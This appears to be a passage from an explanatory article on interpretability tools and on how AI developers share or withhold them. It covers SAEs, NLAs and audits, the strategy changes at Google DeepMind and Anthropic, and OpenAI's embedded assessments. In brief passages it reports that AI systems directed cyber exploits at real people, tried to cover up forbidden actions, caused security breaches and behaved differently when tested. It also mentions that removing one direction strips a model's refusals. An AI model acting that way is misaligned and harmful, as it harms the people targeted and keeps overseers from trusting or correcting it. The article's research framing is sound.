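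Interpretability researchers can do little about the gap between closed models and the best open ones, but they can do more about the gap between the best open models and the older ones that have a full set of tools. The J-lens and its successor take so little computation that researchers can fit them to newer models, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey did with Qwen3.6-27B. Suites of SAEs are more likely to be available only for older models.

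A finding from an older model may still apply to newer ones, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues are cautious about this. They don't recommend tiny models such as GPT-2 small for open-ended research, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI's releases, most of which cover models of about that size. Nanda and colleagues are also cautious about models deliberately trained to misbehave, though they have used some themselves. Such models have one advantage over Opus 4.6, because researchers know what they planted and can check whether a tool finds it.

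### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field's original goal is "probably dead".

The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers first choose a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. They then choose a task that measures progress on a current model, such as suppressing its awareness of a particular test. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering and reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still does exploratory work, but tries to decide within about two weeks whether a line of research is promising.

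SAEs were a large part of the reason. The team spent most of 2024 on them, and for the first half of that year it mainly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now consider this a tactical mistake, because they could not tell from a lower error what an SAE could be used for. The poor results on practical tasks, described earlier, were much more informative. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs were "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

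A year later, Anthropic's team explained its own shift to nearer-term safety work. It had mainly worked towards a full account of how models function, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the shift. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has helped investigate such incidents, including one in cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model represented when it acted.

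### Are outsiders getting methods that developers have left behind?

The timing of Gemma Scope 2 raises this question. Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority in March 2025 and announced its change of strategy on 1 December. Three weeks later, it announced this second, much larger suite of SAEs and transcoders on the same forum.

| Method | Status inside the companies | What outsiders received |
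|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Lower priority at Google DeepMind; still in development among Anthropic's fellows | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 |
| Attribution graphs | Used in the Opus 4.6 audit to check an NLA's account | circuit-tracer, May 2025 |
| NLAs | Used in two audits, with more planned | Code and trained pairs, May 2026 |
| Steering along a difference between two prompts | Used to suppress awareness of tests | Nothing needed beyond an open model |

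Anthropic released NLAs while it was using them in its own audits, so they don't fit the description. Even for SAEs, a lower research priority doesn't mean that researchers have stopped using them, and work on improving the method has continued. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a new kind of SAE that they developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

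A release can also make an expensive method worth trying early, because users do not have to do the training themselves. Nanda, Engels and colleagues thought that SAEs did not justify the amount the field was investing in them, but much of that investment goes into training, which Google has already done for Gemma. They also say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can make graphs easily.

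A free suite can still lead people to use it for tasks where a linear probe would work better. Developers can best guard against this by publishing their doubts along with their tools, as Google DeepMind did. One commenter on its strategy post wrote that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for sharing the doubts.

Outsiders may also find uses the developers missed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs detected personal information in text better than other methods did, though not when all the data was in English. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two trainees the team supervised, were using SAEs to study hallucination when they found features that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Strengthening these features made models invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, or decline questions they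 could have answered.

Some critics think the companies have made the wrong choice and somebody should continue the older programme. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that asking in advance how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have answered that question. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that part of the field should follow its curiosity, and call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several. If they are right, university groups are well suited to pursue it because they don't have to investigate recent incidents in commercial models, and they would need the released tools more than the companies do.

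### Reasons to keep the work private

Interpretability could help developers build more capable models. When Anthropic found the cause of Opus 4.6's language switching, it also found a fault that would have made the product worse. Alibaba's Qwen Team has already used SAE features in training. Rivals could use a published method in the same way, so a company that worries about the pace of AI development might choose not to publish. The concern is strongest for methods that trace faults to training data, and weak for a suite of SAEs for an older Gemma model, since a rival could learn little from it about how to train a better model.

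Another worry is misuse, since people can use steering to remove a model's refusals. Withholding SAEs would do little to prevent this, because earlier research by members of the Google team showed that removing a single direction is enough to stop an open model from refusing.

Publication can also spoil a test if the models used in it have been trained on descriptions of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor for the auditing game because it lacked knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. Newer models' training data is likely to cover more of these experiments. A company could keep its test cases private and still release the tool it used on them.

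To protect trade secrets, no company has released tools for its best model. An NLA's verbalizer is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes, so publishing Claude's NLA would mean publishing a version of Claude. An SAE or a J-lens reveals much less, though its dimensions show the width of the model's residual stream, and a lens for every layer shows the number of layers. Outsiders who cannot obtain Claude's activations would have little use for either tool.

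Secrecy does not keep expertise inside a company for long. Dan Mossing, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 work on attribution, also co-wrote Anthropic's NLA paper. Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2023, is now at Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work at Goodfire when OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a partnership or takeover, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

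Staff time may be the most ordinary reason to keep a tool inside the company. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five members in late 2025. If one of them spent two months preparing a release, that would take about 3% of the team's time for the year (2 of 60 person-months). This is manageable, but support and bug fixes could add to it every year. Anthropic has passed that work for circuit-tracer to Decode Research.

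### What outsiders' scrutiny adds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to confirm their audit findings by other means, such as changing prompts and searching training data. But Anthropic's staff chose the transcripts, the checks and the cases to publish, and nobody outside the company can find out how many other NLA readings led to no confirmed finding.

Insiders can be tough critics of their own tools, as Google DeepMind's team was with Gemma Scope. But outsiders found feature absorption in the same suite and tested its SAEs on far more datasets than the team had. Outsiders could also train models with known motives and measure how often the open NLAs' claims about those motives are false. That would help Anthropic, which plans to use NLAs in future audits.

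Open tools also let people learn the work before a company hires them. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Public tools probably helped, but interest in AI also grew enormously over the same period, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Arrangements in between

Companies can also bring outsiders in. The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which researchers work on projects with the company's staff, has been especially productive. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method as a fellow, and fellows also wrote circuit-tracer and developed the J++ lens. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed something similar to NLAs in 2023, and Chalnev later built an NLA independently, so the idea did not require working inside a company. Researchers did need to be inside the company to apply the method to Opus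 4.6 before its release.

MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, works in a similar way, with mentors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Christina Lu led a project there, supervised by Lindsey, on what makes a model behave as an assistant, and later co-authored the NLA paper. These programmes are good at producing tools and researchers but less suited to independent checks, because staff of the company that made the tool supervise the work.

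Embedded assessment is meant to provide such checks. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its researchers could bring methods developed on open models to OpenAI, whose strongest models outsiders cannot examine internally.

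Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the scheme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The level of access is critical for interpretability. An assessor who can only prompt a model faces the same limits as the 137 closed-model papers did, even when working inside OpenAI.

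Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire is also backed by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. A possible sale to OpenAI gives Goodfire a reason to assess the company leniently, while Anthropic's backing gives it a reason to be harsh. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods will have to cover both.

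Embedding also gives very few people access. Four organisations can examine OpenAI's models under its rules, while anyone with suitable hardware can test Gemma Scope 2 and publish whatever they find. The two arrangements can support each other, because an assessor with limited time on site will do better with a tool whose faults outsiders have already found by testing it on open models.
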